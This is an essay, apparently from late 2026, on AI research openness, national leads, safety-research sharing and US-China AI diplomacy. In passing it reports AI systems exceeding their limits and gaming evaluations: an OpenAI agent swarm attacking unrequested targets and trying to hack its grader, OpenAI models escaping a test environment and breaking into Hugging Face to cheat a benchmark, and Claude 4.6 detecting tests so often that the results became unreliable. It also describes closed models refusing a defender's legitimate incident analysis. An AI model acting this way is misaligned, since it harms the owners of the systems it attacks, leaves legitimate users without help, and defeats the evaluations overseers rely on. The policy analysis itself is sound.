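The safety argument for protecting a national lead is meant for people who care only about avoiding an AI catastrophe and might reject an argument based on national advantage. Anthropic says that if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release until it has finished testing.

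A lead gives a developer time to test a model before a rival catches up. Suppose that one country's best model is eight months ahead of its rival's and that testing a new model properly takes five months. The developer can finish the tests and release the model while still three months ahead. If leaks cut the lead to three months, the rival will have an equally capable model two months before full testing ends. The developer must then either accept that or stop testing after three months, with two-fifths of the work undone.

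By the same arithmetic, an eight-month lead leaves time for only one full test if the developer pauses development while it tests. The remaining three months are too short to test the next model unless the country regains some of its lead or the rival slows down too. The developer could preserve its lead by training the next model while it tests the current one, but it should postpone that training if the danger lies in letting an untested model help build its successor.

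A lead can't stop a rival from building the same model eight months later and skipping the tests, but it does give defenders some warning. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. This is probably the best real example of a developer using its lead to make everyone safer, though it involved an early, limited release rather than a pause in development.

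In September, Amodei went further and argued for a slower pace, giving two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack into the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Under his proposal, progress would continue, but developers would take the time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it.

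His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

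*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and attacks Amodei's argument that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pass them, run the risks that the Americans were avoiding and gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted the United States to lengthen its lead, which would allow a longer slowdown, by withholding chips, stopping unauthorised distillation and improving security at AI companies. He believed these measures would widen the lead significantly over three to five years.

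People concerned about China disagree about how much of its lead the United States should give up by slowing down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, would give up none. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because its advantage in computing power matters more than a few months of research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that safety needs many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead would allow.

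### What would make the leader slow down

A lead helps safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and the incentives that make a lead attractive encourage the leader to use it for other things. A government that expects a lead to bring military dominance has a reason to extend it from eight months to sixteen. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, for example, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is still growing and democracies have "breathing room" to write the rules, but the scenario does not include American companies slowing down.

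A national lead also does not reduce competition at home. An American company that is eight months ahead of China but one month ahead of another American company can test for only one month before it loses its lead. Keeping research secret from China can't fix this, so the safety argument depends heavily on Amodei's second step, an agreement among domestic competitors.

The view's main advocates also have money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei published his September essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It went ahead with the sale in November. Tighter controls would hurt the Chinese developers whose cheap open models compete with Claude, and a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's own product. Chinese researchers interviewed by Global Times make the same point, though the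 newspaper has an interest in the dispute too. One of them, Liu Shaoshan, adds that a company becomes more valuable once people regard it as "strategic infrastructure".

Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving firms owned by Chinese companies, which is some evidence against a commercial motive, although the decision also made distillation harder. The commercial motive doesn't show that the argument is wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason not to rely on a company to slow down as promised if slowing becomes expensive.

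Amodei wants to give others more control over the decision. In June he proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could then block a model that failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law with five elements. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the frontier more generally. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

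Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a call for the ability to pace AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. These steps remain voluntary. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Congress had passed no equivalent law for AI by early December 2026.

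A law with real penalties would answer much of the objection, and it would bind every American developer at once, including the competitor one month behind. But it would be hard to maintain as the lead shrinks. If the permitted slowdown depends on the lead, officials must estimate how far behind Chinese laboratories are without inspectors inside them, and any company that dislikes the limit can argue that China has caught up. The limit would then be most likely to be loosened in a close race, when Anthropic itself expects the most pressure to cut testing. Amodei's November essay is less rigid on this point. By Mowshowitz's account, it balances worries about China against the need for safety, and holds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

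### China's reasons for guarding its own models

Chinese officials face the same payoffs as American ones, so they have similar reasons to withhold research. Remler reports that President Xi Jinping describes technology as the main arena of international competition and treats technological self-reliance as a matter of security. The commerce ministry's promise to drop outdated technologies from the export catalogue fits that view. The Communist Party also wants AI that supports its rule, a motive that American supporters of restriction don't share. In 2023, Chinese military commentators warned that Western models could influence users with Western political values.

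American arguments for a lead strengthen these motives. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Bauschard warns of a worse reaction, in which Chinese leaders see an overwhelming American advantage coming and act before it becomes permanent.

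Some people building Chinese models feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his programming skill within a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would go ahead without him, and says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wants developers to supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. He distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI with it, but doesn't conclude that China should guard its own models.

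## The case for open international research

Supporters of open research argue first that a country loses by withholding its research, mainly because it misses the corrections and improvements that foreigners would have made.

The five researchers' company could share its work by publishing a paper on the method, releasing the weights of a model built with it, or selling access to the model over the internet. People call all of these "openness", but a foreigner would get instructions from the paper, a finished model from the weights, and only answers from the paid access. Weights often come with little explanation of how the developer made them. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, points out that Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, which many people call open-source, come without their training code and data.

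### What supporters expect from openness

The oldest argument is that researchers advance faster when they can use each other's results, and economists have looked for this effect in periods when governments cut scientists off from foreign colleagues. A recent example is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Luong (2026) discusses it in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. R1 popularised large mixture-of-experts models, which save computing power by activating only the parts they need. It also helped spread chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Leading US and Chinese developers now use both techniques. But DeepSeek did not invent the mixture-of-experts design, and OpenAI had a reasoning model by September 2024, so R1 is better evidence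 that openness helps existing ideas spread than that it leads to new ones.

DeepSeek also gained from other companies' open weights. It trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's reasoning and says the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. A paper about Qwen would have helped much less, because DeepSeek would first have had to pay to train a similar model from scratch.

Supporters also expect outsiders to find faults that a developer has missed. Readers of a paper can spot an error in the method, while people with the weights can examine the model's inner workings and test it without anyone's permission. Customers without the weights can only test how the model behaves, within the developer's terms. Advocates of open weights often compare this with open-source software, where many programmers read the code and repair it. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read weights line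 by line, and a person who fixes a flaw can't make everyone else install the corrected version.

Openness can also help with recruitment. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and a widely downloaded model brings attention to the company behind it. Luong credits open releases with helping the Chinese start-ups Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, capital and customers. MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

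Open research may reduce suspicion between governments. A government that can download a rival's model can test what the model does instead of guessing. This is only partly reassuring, since the government learns little from a released model about what the developer has kept back.

### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed these benefits against the dangers of a race. He used "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas, so his analysis applies more directly to papers than to model weights.

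In the near term, Bostrom argues, publication spreads existing techniques at very little cost, because one person's use of an algorithm doesn't prevent others from using it. He expected this benefit to be small because developers had already published so much.

Over a longer period, openness also affects the reasons to invest. If a law forced the five researchers' company to publish, its competitors could halve their computing costs too, and the company might spend less on looking for the next method. Bostrom gives several reasons why it might keep spending anyway:

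- Doing original research keeps a company skilled enough to understand and use other people's.
- Copying takes time, so the inventor still has a head start.
- The company may sell something else that the idea makes more valuable, such as technical support.
- The best researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

Openness would also save developers from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom could not say whether a rule forcing everyone to be more open would speed up progress or slow it down. He thought a single developer choosing to publish more would probably speed it up, because other companies' incentives would stay largely intact.

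His main worry is about the final stage before extremely advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them are close behind the leader. A team that needs six months to add controls after the rest of its AI works can't stop for that long if less careful rivals are only weeks behind. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that will go ahead without safeguards.

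Bostrom's argument is close to Anthropic's argument for a national lead, but it favours no particular country. He also sees advantages in a closer race, since a small group would be less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Developers who expect to share those benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. He still considers losing the option to pause an important disadvantage, more important than any general acceleration of research, though he calls his conclusions tentative.

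Krakovna (2016) asked in *Clopen AI*, a response to Bostrom's paper, which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Bostrom's answers vary considerably with the kind of information.

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Good early on, dangerous near the end | Shared methods shorten the leader's advantage |
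| Safety methods and risks | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Outsiders can contribute, and every developer can use the results |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Competitors have less to fear from losing |

He gives another reason to share safety research openly. Developers get regular feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Outside critics should therefore improve safety research more than they improve performance.

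### What has changed since 2017

When Bostrom estimated that more openness would have a small effect, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. That estimate is now out of date, because Luong finds that leading American developers have strong reasons to guard their training know-how, infrastructure designs and data as trade secrets. If a frontier developer published its private methods today, rivals would learn a great deal, so science would benefit more and the developer would lose more of its lead.

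Bostrom also expected the competition for talent to keep companies open about their research. OpenAI and Anthropic have remained among the leading companies while keeping most of their methods private, so high pay and access to computing power seem to make up for researchers publishing less.

The case for early openness has weakened as well. Bostrom reasoned that if advanced AI was still far off, anything a developer published would have spread by the final stage of development anyway. Amodei now talks of dangerous abilities arriving within six to twelve months, so a method published today could still be new when they arrive.

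Chips have become more important in the competition between countries, and sharing algorithms would not remove the American advantage in computing power. As long as that advantage lasts, openness should reduce the United States' lead by less than Bostrom's general argument implies. It would do more to narrow the gaps between American companies, which have more similar amounts of computing power.

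Bostrom suggested that a project could start open and close later, but warned that a reversible policy is not a credible promise to share. Several companies have since changed direction, some more than once. Luong reports that Meta, long the main American champion of open weights, withheld its most powerful Llama 4 model in 2025 and planned a closed successor, partly because DeepSeek had learned from Llama. In August 2026, according to Yicai, Meta returned to open releases and promised the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. That month, Alibaba opened a flagship in its top "Max" class for the first time, but it had reversed course by November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. A government that relies on a foreign company's open models therefore can't count on the next one being open.

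### China's open-weight strategy

China has made the most extensive use of open weights as a national strategy. Luong traces the strategy to the AI plan of 2017, when China was a latecomer and wanted to depend less on foreign proprietary software. Limited access to advanced chips gave China another reason, because companies that build on each other's models don't each have to train one from scratch. By Epoch AI's count, the number of open Chinese models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622.

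Luong describes two feedback loops. In the first, developers around the world download Chinese models and adapt them, and each improvement gives the next developer a better starting point. The second takes place in Chinese industry. For example, a factory adapts a small open model to inspect its products, and the inspections generate data that can't be collected from the internet and that help improve the model. American chip controls have little effect on the second loop because small models need far less computing power than frontier ones.

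Only the first loop depends on international openness. Foreigners can contribute improvements to a Chinese model, but the factory's data stay private and Chinese law restricts sending data abroad. Luong suggests that Congress consider requiring reciprocity for Chinese models on American platforms.

The strategy has clearly won over developers. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites download figures from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. By these figures, Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Luong warns that if developers everywhere build on Chinese models, China could influence the design, data formats and security of AI products far beyond its borders.

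Download counts exaggerate this influence, since one company's servers can fetch the same file many times. Luong also cites a RAND finding that American models received 93 percent of website visits to leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. Open weights have given China a strong position among software developers but a much weaker one among people who only use chatbots.

The licences are also becoming less generous. Yicai reports that cloud companies offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 must sign a separate agreement once their revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, and may have to pay up to 30 percent.

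Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that Beijing has permanently committed to openness. In July 2026, President Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness", then called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance these aims. For now, open releases bring goodwill, and foreign users can run the models on their own chips, which lets Chinese companies save theirs for training. October's draft export catalogue, which gives open releases an automatic licence, fits this reading.

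### The American advocates and their interests

The success of Chinese models set off an argument in Washington in July 2026, when officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using them. On 24 July a group of technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), opposing restrictions on open models. Nvidia's copy of the first version lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

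The letter's signatories argue that businesses and universities can adapt an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, while keeping control of their data, and that the resulting competition lowers prices. They ask Congress and the administration to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend ordinary distillation, but accept that governments may act against unlawful copying.

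The document is narrower than a defence of open research. The signatories want the United States to lead, and they don't promise to publish their own methods or weights. OpenAI and Google could therefore sign it while continuing to sell mainly closed models.

Commercial interest explains much of the support. As Axios notes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, whoever built them. Buyers also want cheap models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that nearly 200 start-ups opposed broad restrictions because these would raise costs and strengthen the larger closed vendors. Anthropic, which depends on selling closed models, was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

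Washington has not adopted a general ban. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the planned voluntary review would exempt open models. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

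In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Mark Jamison argues that foreigners should have access to American AI. This need not involve publishing weights or papers. If Washington turns away legitimate customers, he argues, they will buy from other suppliers, who will still be there after the restrictions end. More users also bring a developer more feedback and more software built around its models. Jamison would still allow restrictions on military uses and hostile governments.

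This is a strong argument against orders like the one that cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it is less convincing as a contrast with China. Jamison was responding to early reports of Chinese controls, and the draft that followed in October leaves foreigners free to use large Chinese models online. He also hopes to make American technology indispensable to other countries. A government that understands this aim and remembers how quickly access disappeared in June has a good reason to keep an open-weight model on its own servers.

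### Attackers can use released weights too

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them once they are released. Replying to the letter on Anthropic's behalf on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He worries about models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because a developer can neither monitor how people use released weights nor keep safeguards on them. Khawam (2026) adds in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints after release.

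The objection is much weaker against the other kinds of openness. A paper on cheaper training is little use to a criminal who doesn't have many chips, and a developer can close an abusive customer's account.

The letter's signatories admit that developers can't control model weights once they release them. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run themselves. They add that closed models can also fail or reach people who would misuse them, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

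An incident that month supported their reply. During a test, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in-house.

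Developers could fix the closed models' refusals by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. But a company under attack may not have been approved. Closed weights also didn't prevent the attack, which came from models that OpenAI itself was testing.

The reply works better for software than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it within days. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but waiting for demonstrated harm is too dangerous when the harm could be a pandemic.

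Amodei's alternative, which he proposed in June, is mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release. Whether a developer could publish a model's weights would depend on the test results, not on a general rule about openness. He accepts that this would work only if the tests were global, so the Chinese government would also have to agree to them.

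## The case for sharing safety research while withholding capability research

Testing every powerful model in the world, as Amodei proposes, would require American and Chinese developers to share some of what they know about testing. Some people who want their own country to stay ahead would accept that, and propose that rivals share research that makes AI safer but withhold research that makes it more powerful.

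### Why a country might help a rival with safety

Sharing capability research is a prisoner's dilemma because each country loses when the other catches up. Safety research is different because an accident in one country can harm the other. Suppose a serious accident with a Chinese model would do 100 points of harm to the United States and has a 3 percent chance of happening. If an American test for a dangerous fault would cut that chance to 2 percent, giving the test to Chinese developers reduces the expected harm to the United States by 1 point. The test might also teach them something that shortens the American lead, a loss of 0.2 points. The United States still comes out 0.8 points ahead, even if China shares nothing in return.

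If a training technique made an accident less likely by the same amount, but sharing it meant giving up 3 points of lead, sharing would leave the United States 2 points worse off. In general, a country benefits from sharing when D × Δp > L, where D is the damage an accident would do to that country, Δp is the fall in the accident's probability, and L is the value of the lead given up.

Nobody can measure these quantities well. The calculation also assumes that Chinese developers wouldn't respond to better safety by taking bigger risks, though some models of AI races predict that they would. But it explains why a government might help a rival it doesn't trust. The United States did so in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

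*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share with little harm to themselves. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison slightly understates the risk of sharing AI safety research, because Airbus can learn almost nothing about building a faster aircraft from a crash report, whereas a report on an AI agent that broke out of its test environment also reveals how capable the agent was.

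### What each transfer would reveal

The most careful study of this problem is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They describe four dangers for a state that works on safety with a rival:

- The work may make the most advanced AI more powerful everywhere.
- It may help the rival's AI more than the state's own.
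- It may expose other secrets, such as weak points in the state's digital infrastructure.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification tools and shared protocols than on test methods and shared infrastructure. They don't assess interpretability or training methods for alignment, but the same four dangers apply to both.

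An incident report describes what an AI system did wrong and what harm followed. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. Two governments that wanted to exchange reports would first have to agree on what counts as an incident and who must hear about it. That agreement would reveal almost nothing, because it would only record what both sides already know. The reports can reveal more. If an American model escaped from a test environment, a one-line warning would be enough to make Chinese developers check their own models. A full account of the software flaw it used would help them more, but it would also show them how to attack any American system with the same flaw.

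**Verification tools** let one side check a claim the other has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. A well-designed tool confirms the claim and discloses little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. It is harder to limit what inspectors learn in a data centre, since they may notice which chips and security systems it uses. A rival that helps write the tool could also build in a way to fake compliance. The suggested remedy is to develop the tool in public and pay outsiders to find its flaws.

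This area looks like the easiest to share, but many of these tools barely exist, so neither side has much to offer. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification don't yet work for language models, and methods of checking computing use are at an early stage.

Software for testing models reveals little about capability research, and Britain's safety institute already publishes its own, Inspect. Tests for false or biased answers are also fairly harmless to share. A joint test of an unreleased model is much riskier because the visiting testers need privileged access to it.

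Interpretability is the study of how a model's inner workings produce its answers. A developer can publish an interpretability method and keep its model's weights private, since others can apply the method to their own models. Detailed findings about one frontier model are more sensitive because they may show how the developer built it. An engineer who understands why a model fails can often make it more capable as well as safer.

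**Safeguards against misuse.** Developers can filter material about weapons out of the training data, or monitor what users ask. Someone who knows exactly how a monitor works can look for ways around it, and a detailed list of filtered topics shows which information is dangerous. Still, the United States may benefit more from sharing these safeguards than from sharing any other safety research. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, filtering the training data is currently the hardest safeguard for users to remove from an open-weight model. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and Americans would be safer if those developers used a good filter. The Consensus also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would reveal nothing about anyone's AI.

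Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly develop standards for protecting model weights without disclosing their own defences. Both governments want to keep weights away from criminals. But each may also want its spies to be able to steal the other's weights, and a shared standard would make that harder.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training methods for alignment are the hardest category, and one of them has a history long enough to learn from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps:

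1. People look at pairs of outputs from a model and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices.
3. The developer trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They were working on a central problem in alignment, which is how to teach an AI system goals that nobody can write as a formula. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements.

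Five years later, in 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training a model to do what people wanted had improved its usefulness more than making it a hundred times larger. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of safety research with "capability externalities", meaning that it also improves performance. RLHF made models safer and far more commercially valuable, but Bucknall and colleagues add that users can still bypass the safeguards of models trained with it.

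Suppose that in 2017 the US government had allowed safety research to be shared abroad but restricted capability research. Officials would almost certainly have approved reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because its inventors developed it for safety and demonstrated it on simulated robots and video games. A stricter rule against sharing anything that makes a model more useful would have blocked RLHF, but also much other alignment research, since a model that reliably does what people ask is more useful almost by definition.

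Sorting research by its purpose therefore doesn't work well, and it may be better to look at what would be shared. A company using RLHF has the general method, a large collection of human judgements, the reward model it trained on them, and a record of what went wrong, such as models learning to flatter the people who rate them. The judgements and the reward model cost a lot to produce and would save a competitor time. The record of failures would mostly serve as a warning. The company could share that record and keep the rest, although a competitor that used it to stop its model from flattering people would also have a better product.

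The timing of sharing also matters, because once both countries use a method, neither loses much of a lead by comparing notes on its faults. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about protocols, which are low-risk when they codify knowledge that everyone has. But sharing what everyone already knows may not add much safety. A new alignment method that only one country has could prevent far more accidents, but its government will also be most reluctant to release such a method.

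I think the two kinds of research can be separated only by degree, case by case, and officials will sometimes get it wrong.

Neither American nor Chinese law currently distinguishes safety research from capability research. American export rules have no category for safety research, and China's draft catalogue would require a licence even for AI that helps defenders find software flaws.

### Tests that show a rival what to aim for

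Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a different problem. A developer needs them to find out whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. But a team that wanted a model with those abilities could use the same tests to measure its progress. If a computer can grade the answers, the team could even train the model on the score.

Good testers also try to get the best performance out of a model, since otherwise they might declare it safe when it is only badly prompted. The techniques they find can be useful outside testing. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models.

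A test's subject matter can be secret too. A realistic test of cyberattack skills may draw on knowledge of real defences, and a test about pathogens has to identify the steps an amateur would find difficult. As Just Security pointed out, some of a model's answers may count as controlled information under American law.

A shared safety test can also help by giving developers a target. A developer that aims for a high score on a test of how often a model refuses to help an attacker may end up with a safer model. This works only if the model behaves the same way outside the test, and some models can now detect when they are being tested. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Sharing a test widely could make this problem worse, because descriptions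 of the test may end up in the next model's training data.

Rivals could instead agree on thresholds, such as a level of biological capability above which nobody should publish a model's weights, and keep their test questions private. But each side would then have to trust the other's measurements. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. If these environments become reliable, an American tester could examine a Chinese model without revealing the questions.

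### Exchanges among scientists and safety institutes

Scientists have cooperated more on AI safety across borders than governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to produce *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divided safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. A second meeting there in May 2026 added a fourth area, preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention misses. The 2026 contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

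These companies agreed on which problems matter, and that is much easier than sharing solutions. The list of contributors includes people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office and a research academy under China's industry ministry, but it names no American government agency.

The national safety institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models, have exchanged more technical material. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. An international network of institutes also ran a trial exercise with Britain's Inspect software and Moonshot, a Singaporean equivalent. These efforts show that governments can test models together, but they are weak evidence that rivals would do so, because China was not among the network's founding members.

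On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a broader agreement. The "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. It is only a proposal, and a promise to disclose incidents would leave open how much technical detail each country had to provide.

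### The US-China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under President Trump in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams also discussed AI.

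At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement used "AI".

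The channel could be useful even if it never carried technical information. Suppose a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the American government, and American officials could use the channel to tell them quickly that it was an accident. But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

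China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that specialists at a Brookings Institution event in October favored modest first steps. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to contain powerful models and how to test systems that notice they are being tested. Neither country would have to accept binding limits first. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He preferred working on standards and guidelines.

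In a speech on 10 November, Bessent went further than the September agreement, saying that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). This is the closest that either government has come to adopting the proposal to share safety research. But "best practices" could mean anything from general principles to working test software, and only sharing the software would raise the problems of targets and leaked techniques.

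Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (Reuters via AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but Bessent described no way of checking it. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined the minimum (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also disagreed in public, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi wanting AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

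Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had given the other a test, an incident report or any other technical material. They also don't appear to have published an account of the November round of the dialogue. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, called the September agreement a good first step but pointed out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

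### Talks and controls side by side

Tighter controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Both have added restrictions during the same months in which they arranged the dialogue.

| 2026 | Talks | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | News of a planned AI dialogue emerges on 21 July | The United States bars foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days in June |
| August and September | Officials meet in New York; the leaders agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | The Defense Department tells 30 American universities to audit their work with listed foreign institutions |
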